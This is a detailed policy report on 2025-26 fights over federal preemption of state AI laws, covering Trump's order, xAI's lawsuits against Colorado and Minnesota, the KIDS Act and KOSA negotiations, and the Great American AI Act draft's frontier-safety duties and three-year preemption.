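The order's exception for child safety, in section 8(b), applies only to the "legislative recommendation called for in subsection (a)". The two advisers may not propose preempting state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own use of AI, and other topics may be exempted too. The exception does not cover the task force, the Commerce evaluation, the funding conditions or the two commissions. Under the order's terms, the Justice Department could therefore sue over a state's child-safety law on chatbots, and Commerce could hold the same law against the state when deciding its broadband funding.

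Even within section 8 the protection has a gap, because it covers only "otherwise lawful" state laws. An adviser who thought a child-safety law violated the First Amendment could recommend preempting it. A state also could not sue to enforce the exception, because under section 9 the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The order's introduction includes protecting children among the aims of a national framework, but that framework is a law the president hopes Congress will pass. The White House followed the exception, at least in outline, when it published its legislative framework in March 2026.

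The list omits catastrophic risk, consumer protection and discrimination. The order therefore offered nothing to AI safety advocates or civil-rights groups, and a limited promise about future legislation to child-safety groups.

### The case against a patchwork, and how governors answered

The administration's main argument is that companies cannot reasonably comply with fifty sets of rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the result "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime", and the order adds that it is hardest on start-ups. Trump had made the same case for the defense bill provision in a post quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), asking for "one Federal Standard" and warning about competition from China. The administration also objects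 in the order that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders.

This argument is stronger against some state laws than others. Colorado's AI Act applied to developers and to the many businesses that used their systems, and the state's governor had worried about the cost of compliance. SB 53 spares small developers its heaviest duties, so displacing it would do little for start-ups. The complaint that states regulate beyond their borders applies better to the frontier laws, since a voter in Texas has no say in what California requires of a model that people use everywhere. An executive order does not fix that problem, because even if every suit and funding condition succeeded, companies would face fewer state rules but still have no national standard.

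Governors' positions did not follow party lines. Several Republican governors had opposed the defense bill provision, and Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida had argued against displacing state laws by executive order. Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the moratorium. Other Democratic governors, including Hochul and Pritzker, kept signing AI laws. This fits Bullock's expectation that threats to grants would matter most in smaller conservative states.

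Utah is one of those states, and the White House intervened there early. On February 12, 2026, it sent a letter opposing HB 286, a bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House. The bill covered both frontier safety plans and child-protection plans, so it combined the first and second classes of state law. The White House did not need the order to send a letter, and the task force cannot sue over a bill that has not become law. But section 5 of the order raises the possibility of making federal grants depend on what a legislature enacts, so a state that hoped for grants had reason to consider that section when it read the letter.

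The White House letter shows that including child protection was not enough to make the bill acceptable to the administration, even though it was a Republican bill. The letter does not prove that the White House objected to the child-protection half. A bill that combines safety plans with child-protection plans gives safety advocates and child-safety groups the same text to defend. A frontier-only federal law would displace the safety plans in such a bill and probably leave the child-protection plans in force, so the two groups would no longer be defending the same text.

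### Colorado's law

The order names one state's law as an example, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to block it on April 9, 2026. The legislature had by then postponed the law to June 30. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out four constitutional claims:

- the law would force xAI to change Grok's training and answers to match Colorado's views, and to publish statements about bias, in violation of the First Amendment;
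- it regulates development that takes place entirely outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices;
- its main terms are too vague;
- it denies equal protection, because it exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, relying only on equal protection in its complaint. It argued that the law's duty to prevent unintentional disparities pushes companies to take race and sex into account, and that the diversity exemption openly permits them to discriminate. The court let the department join, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs called the intervention the federal government's first attempt under the December order to invalidate a state AI law, in National Law Review's *The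 Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the case had come out of the Commerce review (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

The department's claim rested on the Colorado act's duty to prevent disparities and its diversity exemption, not on a patchwork of state laws. The frontier laws contain neither provision, so the claim would not transfer to them. Two of xAI's claims might, because SB 53, like the Colorado act, compels companies to publish statements and applies to models they train in other states. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, thought the intervention could encourage challenges to other state AI laws.

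Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to pause the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order bars Weiser from enforcing the law over any conduct up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the lawsuit. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the order suspended all of it in practice. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, complained in Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) that officials had "once again" delayed protecting their constituents.

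The legislature then replaced the act. SB 26-189 passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel, and Polis signed it on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new statute drops the duty of reasonable care against discrimination, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. A business must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days. They can then correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's general anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the new statute divides liability under them between developers and users of a system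 according to fault. The attorney general remains the only enforcer and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

Squire Patton Boggs attributed the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration. State representative Brianna Titone told Government Technology that work on it began in the 2025 special session, so xAI's suit had no real relevance. The dates mostly support her. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the act in 2024, and KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) names Weiser among five other prominent Democrats who successfully pressed for a delay in 2025. Polis's working group published its narrower proposal on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued.

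But the legislature had failed to agree on a rewrite in two regular sessions and a special one, and it passed the new version less than three weeks after the Justice Department stepped in. The president had also singled out the law before the working group reported. Most likely, Colorado's leaders already wanted a weaker law and federal pressure made it easier to finish one. Either way, the state law the administration had criticised most disappeared without Congress or a court preempting it, and the civil-rights groups that had defended it lost to officials of the party they usually count on.

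The lawsuit continued after the act was replaced. xAI had signalled that it would file a new request for an injunction, due by June 11, and the April order protects companies from enforcement of the new statute on the same terms as the original. The new statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the court blocks it. EPIC thinks that some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot, since the new statute dropped many of the provisions xAI was challenging.

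### The Federal Trade Commission's statement

Section 7 of the order relies on conflict preemption. The theory is that if a state makes a developer change a truthful answer into a false one, the developer can't obey the state without breaking the federal law against deceiving consumers. The order's example is Colorado's old act, on the ground that a company might have to falsify results to avoid treating protected groups differently.

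The FTC issued a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, sixteen weeks after the order's deadline. By then Colorado had repealed the act used as an example, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the replacement does not require companies to correct a system's predictions or scores. The theory was doubtful even for the old act. A hiring program's ranking of applicants is a prediction, and an employer who adjusts it to avoid unlawful discrimination does not necessarily say anything false. A company worried about misleading people could also disclose the adjustment.

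The theory matters less for the other classes of state law. SB 53 requires plans, reports and adherence to a developer's own framework, none of which makes a model give a false answer. California's companion-chatbot law restricts what a chatbot may say about suicide, but refusing to answer is not giving a false answer. Policy statements also carry less force than regulations, because they set out how an agency interprets the law, and a judge who reads the statute differently need not follow them.

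### Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude images

A second xAI lawsuit tested how much protection the child-safety exception gives state laws. Minnesota's HF 1606 forbids owners of websites, apps and programs from letting users make realistic AI images of a real person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. Only one state lawmaker voted against it. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment.

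On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in this case, which lets the government comment without becoming a party. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department took no position on the injunction and said it shared Minnesota's aim of fighting sexual abuse imagery. But it objected that the state law reaches further than federal statutes. Those apply only when someone acts knowingly and, for images of adults, without consent, whereas Minnesota's law could punish a platform for an image that an adult made of himself. The department gave the example of a picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also cited the president's orders, in which he complained about "50 discordant" state standards, and warned states against "excessive measures" that hinder national and economic security.

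It is debatable whether HF 1606 is a child-safety law. It protects adults as well as children, and much of the department's criticism concerned adults, but Minnesota's lawyers defended it largely as a response to child sexual abuse material generated by tools such as Grok. If the exception in section 8 had applied to the whole order, the department would at least have had to explain why it did not cover HF 1606. Instead, the department used the order's language about a patchwork against a law that almost no state legislators had opposed.

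Attorney General Keith Ellison, unlike Weiser, fought the case. Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. In the second ruling, he found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that a company in real fear of harm would have sued sooner (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

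xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended enforcement of the ban while it considers the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Minnesota therefore cannot enforce the ban for now, although no court has yet ruled that it is unconstitutional or that federal law preempts it.

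## The offers to trade preemption for a children's online safety law

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the federal legislative recommendation that Trump's December order had called for. It asked Congress to override state AI laws and protect children in the same law. The 2025 moratorium had failed partly because its exception for child safety looked unreliable, so it made sense to offer new federal protections. Over the next few months, the House passed a children's bill with its own preemption clauses. White House officials also offered to support the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which many child-safety advocates wanted, in exchange for limits on state AI laws.

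### The March framework and Blackburn's bill

The White House's four-page framework mainly asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. "Undue burdens" is a loose test that does not confine preemption to any one class of state law. A company could apply it to the yearly audits in Illinois's frontier law as readily as to Colorado's rules on discrimination.

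The White House also named powers that Congress should leave to the states, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases National Legislative Policy Framework for AI*. States would keep control of zoning for AI infrastructure and of their own use of AI. They could also enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI companies, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers".

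That last phrase revives the dispute over the 2025 exception. If "general applicability" modifies the whole phrase, a state could use its ordinary ban on deceptive practices against a chatbot company but might lose a statute written specifically for chatbots, such as California's SB 243. If "particular laws to protect children" is read separately, SB 243 survives. The first reading would protect fewer laws than the president's instruction in December, when he told his advisers not to propose preempting any lawful child-safety laws.

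The White House proposed account settings to protect children's privacy and tools for parents to track device use, according to NTD's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). It also wanted AI platforms open to minors to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm. *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the proposal for "commercially reasonable, privacy protective" age checks, which a parent's statement of the child's age might satisfy. IAPP also notes that several recommendations cover services "likely to be accessed by minors". Under that test, a company could owe duties to children it had not identified, whereas a test of actual knowledge would let it wait until it learned a user's age.

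Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed her own federal framework in December 2025. IAPP reports that it contains KOSA and deals extensively with age verification. She and the White House both wanted one federal law, but Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* concludes that her bill would place "significantly more prescriptive requirements" on companies that develop or deploy AI. In 2025 she wanted Congress to pass children's protections before blocking state laws, but by June 2026 she was negotiating with the White House over a package that would do both at once.

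### The House KIDS Act and chatbots

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), on March 3. Committee Republicans advanced it two days later without an agreement with Democrats. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) quotes Guthrie's defence that "the absence of bipartisan consensus cannot be an excuse for inaction". Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, replied that the bills would leave children "less safe online than they are today".

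The KIDS Act combined six bills on subjects including pornography, social media and video games. According to *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, from Rep. Guthrie's office, platforms would have to turn on their most protective settings for minors by default and limit features that lead to compulsive use. One part of the bill is called the Kids Online Safety Act, but it differs from the Senate bill of that name and expressly imposes no duty of care.

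The March text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), has a separate title on chatbots. A chatbot provider would have to:

- tell a minor that the chatbot is an AI system, at the first interaction and whenever the minor asks;
- give details of a crisis hotline when the minor raises suicide;
- have policies for advising a break after three hours of continuous use;
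- have policies on sexual material and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

The chatbot also could not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. These duties would apply only if the provider knew a user was under 17 or wilfully disregarded the user's age.

Section 407 would displace any state law that "conflicts with this title". It exempts tort, contract, trespass and product-liability law, criminal penalties, and consumer-protection laws of general applicability. SB 243 does not clearly fit any of these exemptions, because California wrote it for companion chatbots. Whether it survived would depend mainly on what "conflicts" means.

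SB 243 requires procedures to prevent content about suicide, but the March text requires only the hotline details, and its list of harms that providers' policies must address does not include suicide. An operator can obey both laws, so on the ordinary reading they do not conflict and California keeps its rule. But the operator could argue that Congress considered suicide and chose a lighter duty, and that California's heavier duty obstructs that choice. The bill does not define "conflicts", so a court would have to decide. California has the better argument, since nothing in the chatbot title forbids additional safeguards, but it might have to litigate for years to establish that.

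The exemption for injury suits has a weakness too. It provides that "nothing in subsection (a)", the express preemption clause, preempts state tort law. It does not mention implied preemption, the ground on which Honda won *Geier* despite a savings clause. A family suing a chatbot company for negligence would probably still have a case, but the company could argue that the suit obstructed the federal scheme.

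Other parts of the March text went further than the chatbot clause and would have displaced state laws even if they didn't conflict with the federal rules. These parts covered age checks for pornography sites, messaging controls for teenagers, market research on minors and safeguards in online games. AAJ (2026), a trial lawyers' association, objected to the cumulative effect of these overlapping clauses. It also said the bill clashed with state laws that hold a platform responsible when it should reasonably have known that a child was using it.

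None of these clauses concerned catastrophic risk. The KIDS Act would have left SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 in force but put parts of the chatbot laws in doubt, the reverse of what a frontier-only law would do.

### The attorneys general prefer the Senate bill

The Senate's KOSA, S. 1748, would set minimum protections for minors and let states go further. It would impose a duty of care, which Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti (2026) described as an obligation to protect children from foreseeable harms and addictive design features. Forty state attorneys general endorsed the bill on February 11, 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress To Adopt Senate KOSA Bill* (2026). They opposed its House counterpart, which "merely requires" companies to have reasonable policies on a limited list of harms. They said many companies already had such policies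 and children were still being hurt.

State attorneys general (2026) repeated these objections in a letter against the KIDS Act on May 26. They argued that the act would displace conflicting state laws on obscenity, social media, games and chatbots, and let federal officials intervene in and override states' enforcement of the act. They also complained that the act disclaimed a duty of care and any requirement that social media platforms check users' ages. They thought it was "too soon to shut down the 'laboratories of democracy'" because states could respond to new technology faster than Congress.

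On chatbots, the attorneys general objected to the definition of a provider, which would exclude a company whose chat function is "incidental" to the main purpose of its website or app. They called this a "gaping enforcement loophole", and their concern was reasonable. A social network that added an AI companion could argue that its main purpose was still sharing posts, even if some teenagers used the companion for hours a day.

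The letter was less precise about preemption. It described all of the bill's preemption clauses as displacing "conflicting" state law, although several also displaced laws that did not conflict. It also called the preemption "sweeping", which fits the clauses on messaging and games better than the one on chatbots. Enforcers still had a practical reason for concern, because the bill did not specify how courts should recognise a conflict, and companies would raise preemption as a defence in case after case.

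The letter has 44 signatures, from 42 states, the District of Columbia and the Northern Mariana Islands. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act, H.R. 7757* gives the same total. The figure of 45 comes from the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Joins Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Federal Legislation*, which adds the U.S. Virgin Islands, whose attorney general did not sign the letter.

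The signatories gave no party labels, but about 19 were Republicans and 24 were Democrats. Reuters, in a report published in the Miami Herald, counted "more than a dozen" Republicans and described a rift between them and House Republicans. Skrmetti and Dave Yost of Ohio, both Republicans, sponsored the letter with the Democrats William Tong of Connecticut and Anne Lopez of Hawaii. West Virginia's attorney general signed, although neither he nor his governor had joined the 2025 letters against the moratorium. Kentucky, Guthrie's state, was one of the eight states whose attorneys general did not sign.

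Skrmetti accused the House of handing "Big Tech a shield instead of setting a standard". *WA Attorney General joins 43 others*, in Seattle's Child, reports that the Children's Alliance and other groups also called for a "no" vote on the bill.

### The House rewrites the bill

Four weeks after the letter, the House prepared a revised text for a vote, the *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated June 22. The March version would have barred states from requiring age checks for pornography sites. The revised clause displaced only conflicting laws and expressly allowed states to give minors "greater protection". The revised social media provisions would also treat a platform as knowing that a user was a minor if it should have known, which met part of AAJ's objection.

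Pallone, who had opposed the March version, defended the new one. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that its authors intended states to be able to pass and enforce stronger laws, "including those with a duty of care". The Congressional Record's *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* shows that Guthrie brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed it, according to *KIDS Act*, from the office of Rep. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican who voted against it.

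The new wording did not satisfy leading Democrats in the Senate. Maria Cantwell said the House's preemption language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, KOSA's co-sponsor, told Axios that preemption "should not be a part of it, period". His position was stricter than that of the attorneys general, who had accepted a federal minimum as long as states could exceed it. Cantwell and Pallone were arguing about how judges would interpret the wording. An undefined word, such as "conflicts" in the March draft, could leave much for judges to decide.

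### The June talks

The White House was meanwhile pursuing a separate exchange with Blackburn. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that the administration was negotiating to preempt some state AI laws in return for supporting priorities in Congress. Blackburn's spokesperson said that she was "spearheading the negotiation". Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, listed three bills in the package:

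- the Senate version of KOSA;
- the App Store Accountability Act, on age verification;
- the NO FAKES Act, on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

The NO FAKES Act dealt with the same problem as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. If the White House could deliver it along with KOSA, Blackburn would get much of what she had demanded in 2025, although none of the three bills was the privacy framework she had also wanted.

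White House officials tested the offer at a meeting that month with the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network, and the Ethics and Public Policy Center. The officials included Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, according to *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026), which relies on five anonymous sources. Staff from the offices of Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Melania Trump also attended. At least two of the groups are conservative, and their support might have reassured Republican senators. Common Sense Media was not one of the four, and nobody had consulted it on the 2025 compromise either.

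The number of state laws the White House wanted to preempt in return remained unsettled. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* reported that the package would block state AI regulation for three years, while The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) described conflict preemption, which is much narrower. The difference would have mattered a great deal to AI safety advocates. A three-year block could have suspended SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and none of the reported bills included a federal rule on catastrophic risk to replace them. Under conflict preemption, all three would probably have survived, because a law about social media and app stores has little bearing on how a company tests a frontier model.

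### The case for the exchange

One argument for a deal is that neither side could pass what it wanted alone. The Senate had passed a children's online safety package in 2024, but it did not become law, and the White House had twice failed to get preemption through Congress. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, opposes the exchange but calls the talks a "rare opening" for lawmakers with stalled children's bills. Republicans also faced an election in November, and Mitchell presented the package as possibly their last chance before then to pass protections for children and defend their claim to be the party of families. One conservative leader, who also had reservations about preemption, told her it was the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of "the populist AI revolt".

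The Daily Signal article makes the more substantial argument. It concedes that a federal floor lets states adopt stronger protections, but objects that companies would still face different rules in every state. It argues that conflict preemption would establish one national duty of care for social media and a national system of age verification, while leaving states free to address problems Congress had not resolved. Careful drafting could achieve this, but the argument is a weaker defence of a three-year block on state AI laws, because the block would also cover problems that Congress had done nothing about.

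A three-year limit could still have made the bargain attractive to child-safety groups. They would have gained federal protections that probably outlasted the preemption, and state AI laws could have come back into force when it ended. But the groups had reason to doubt that the preemption would end on time, since Congress made its temporary preemption of state credit-reporting laws permanent in 2003.

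The larger problem for parents is that the two sides of the trade cover different products. KOSA sets standards for social media and gaming platforms, so a family worried about a companion chatbot would have given up state rules on that chatbot in return for federal rules on other services. Congress could have regulated chatbots without asking for this concession. In June, Senators John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California proposed a bill that would require yearly independent child-safety audits of chatbot providers and preserve state laws that are at least as protective (Sen. Curtis's office's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026)).

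### An offer without a law

By June 24 the negotiators were struggling. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that children's online safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws and that White House factions disagreed about how broad the preemption should be. The House and Senate were also far apart on key provisions. Leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee had begun trying to add their own online safety measures to the annual defense bill, which gave supporters a way to pursue those measures without the preemption trade.

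Free-speech and free-market critics objected for different reasons. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted relief from state AI rules but thought the package would "trade free expression online for free markets". A deal meant to win over opponents of preemption therefore risked losing some supporters.

In mid-July The Daily Signal still described the White House and Blackburn as exploring a compromise. The talks never publicly broke down, but they had not produced a law by early November, when 45 attorneys general again urged Congress to pass the Senate's KOSA. *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) cites a new example of state enforcement, a $17 billion multistate settlement with Meta that requires daily time limits and restrictions on night-time use for minors on Facebook and Instagram. The attorneys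 general argued that a settlement binds only one company, while KOSA would extend protection to the whole industry and let states add more.

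## The Great American AI Act draft, which would preempt laws on AI development

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed federal safety duties on frontier developers and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. At the time, White House officials were offering a children's online safety law in exchange for preemption. Unlike the White House's package and the 2025 moratorium, the draft included a federal standard on catastrophic risk, but ARI and other safety groups still opposed it.

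Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, had motivated her. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined in releasing the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors wanted comments before introducing it as a bill, and wrote in an op-ed quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that the draft "isn't a final product".

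### Federal duties for frontier developers

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) takes most of its definitions from California's SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 computing operations for a frontier model. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Those with revenue above $50 million would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. SB 53 requires incident reports from frontier developers of any size, so those with revenue below $50 million would lose that state duty without gaining a federal one. There are probably few such companies, given the cost of training these models.

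The draft's audits would go well beyond what SB 53 requires. Every six months, an outside auditor would check whether a large developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, would license the auditors and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence from the industry. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts CAISI's current funding at $15 million a year, and the draft would authorise $100 million. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" (enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk), a judgement that SB 53 leaves to the company.

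State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and audits, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. They could not start a case against a company that the Justice Department was already suing over the same violation.

Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety introduced so far, mainly because it let federal officials write detailed rules. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing very little, and he cited xAI's cursory safety framework as an example. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks. In Illinois, developers will pay their own auditors under vague statutory standards, so he expected auditors to compete for business by being lenient. Federal licensing of auditors might prevent that if the department took the job seriously, but Bullock was unsure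 it would, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

He also found two serious gaps. The draft protected employees only when they reported a violation of federal law, so an engineer who warned officials about a lawful but dangerous project would have no federal protection. The draft also set no clear penalty for developers who left a risk at a level their auditor considered unacceptable, although it penalised them for failing to hire an auditor, denying the auditor access, failing to file reports or keep records, or misrepresenting the results. Trahan's office told critics it might be willing to fix both problems.

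### Why the preemption was broader than frontier-only

Section 121 barred states from having any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The clause had no computing threshold and did not mention catastrophic risk. It also counted anyone who fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further for a particular purpose) as a developer. A small company that fine-tuned a model to write advertisements would therefore be exempt from state rules on development and have no obligations under the new federal ones.

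Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would "preempt" two California transparency laws, AB 2013 and part of SB 942. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between the two. The two groups of laws differ in whether Congress would replace them with anything comparable.

The draft would preempt AB 2013, which makes developers publish documentation about their training data, without creating a federal equivalent. Trahan's office objected that AB 2013 applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier companies, and said the draft would concentrate reporting on the frontier companies. But the report the draft requires from those companies covers such things as a model's intended use and risk assessments, not its training data. The draft would also displace SB 942's requirement to mark AI-generated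 images, video and audio, and a federal standards agency would develop voluntary guidelines instead. Trahan's office did not say which part of SB 942 would survive. The free detection tool is the most likely to, but it would be less useful if companies stopped marking what their systems produce.

Trahan's office also seems to have read "development" more broadly than the draft defines it. The draft defines development as what a developer does before releasing a model, such as choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It expressly exempts laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. California could argue that both laws regulate such activities, because AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, so some companies have to post their documentation years after release, and a system marks an image when a user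 generates it. If the draft preempted both laws anyway, companies could challenge many other state laws that require them to describe how they built a model or to prepare its output in a certain way.

Bullock thought several more laws were at risk.

| State rule | Would the draft displace it? | What the draft would put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes, according to Trahan's office | Frameworks, incident reports and audits every six months |
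| California's AB 2013 on training data | Yes, according to Trahan's office | No duty to describe training data |
| SB 942's rule on marking AI output | Yes, according to Trahan's office | Voluntary standards |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly, according to Bullock | Nothing |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 on automated decisions | Almost certainly, according to Bullock | Nothing |
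| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Possibly, according to Bullock | Nothing |

Trahan's office said that state laws on child sexual abuse material would survive, but that assurance may not cover all of the Texas law. It applied to general laws, such as a ban on possessing the images. Texas also forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing them, which explicitly regulates development.

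### A chatbot that must refuse to help with self-harm

If a state required companies to train companion chatbots to refuse requests for help with self-harm, the draft would preempt that law. California's SB 243 does not go that far. The draft's definition of development includes "determining training or fine-tuning objectives", and the state would be choosing an objective for the company. The exception for general laws would not apply because the law would cover only AI, and the exception for activities after deployment would not apply because training happens before deployment.

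The state could instead forbid companies to offer a companion chatbot that helps users harm themselves. This looks like a rule about use, and the draft expressly spares laws on the "offering" of AI products, but a company could argue that the new law has the same effect as the old one. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling certain meat worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to give. By the same reasoning, if training is the only realistic way to make a chatbot refuse, a ban on offering one that doesn't refuse works as a command to train it.

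The case would then depend on whether companies could comply without training their models to behave differently. A filter that detects talk of suicide and displays a hotline number could make the crisis referrals that SB 243 requires. It runs after deployment and leaves the model unchanged, so at least that part of the law would probably survive. A filter is less likely to keep a chatbot from encouraging self-harm over weeks of ambiguous conversation. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition letter organised by a progressive advocacy group, argued that AI companies do their real safety work during training and treat filters as a weak last defence. A company could use that point against the state, because the more a chatbot's safety depends on training, the easier it is to argue that a law requiring safe behaviour really regulates training.

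The state's best reply is that if courts always accepted this argument, the exception for "offering" would cover almost nothing. That reply might well succeed, but no precedent settles the matter, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock considers Idaho's chatbot law one of these uncertain cases. A state could also face a challenge if it ordered a company to correct a chatbot already on the market. The usual correction is fine-tuning, which under the draft makes the company the developer of a new fine-tuned model. Because the work takes place before that model's release, the order could count as regulating development.

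### The three-year limit

Trahan's office defended the preemption as temporary. It would expire three years after enactment, which the office said would force Congress to stay engaged. But the federal duties on frameworks, incident reports and audits would expire the same day, as would CAISI's statutory authority.

The preemption would take effect on enactment, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors. If the president had signed the draft on January 1, 2027, California would have lost its framework requirement that day, and the federal one might not have begun until January 1, 2028. Both the preemption and the federal requirement would have ended on January 1, 2030, so safety advocates would have given up three years of state law for about two years of federal frameworks and audits. Because each section had its own sunset, a later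 Congress could have renewed the preemption and let the federal duties lapse.

Bullock was most concerned about future state laws. The draft barred states from passing new laws on development as well as enforcing old ones, and he expected AI's growing risks to make stronger state laws politically possible between 2027 and 2029. Because Congress has found it much harder than states to pass AI laws, he feared that a framework adequate for 2026 might stay in place long after it had become inadequate.

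### Objections to the scope of the preemption

On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator from Ohio. The signatories included Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed in February, and Brianna Titone of Colorado.

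In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the legislators objected mainly to how many laws the draft would displace. They listed rules on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, on discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and on privacy. They expected technology companies to use the clause in court against laws that Congress had not meant to displace. They also complained that the draft put no federal framework in place of the state protections. This was true of the laws they had listed, but the draft did include a federal framework for frontier safety. The letter did not mention catastrophic risk or the three frontier laws, although a safety group published it.

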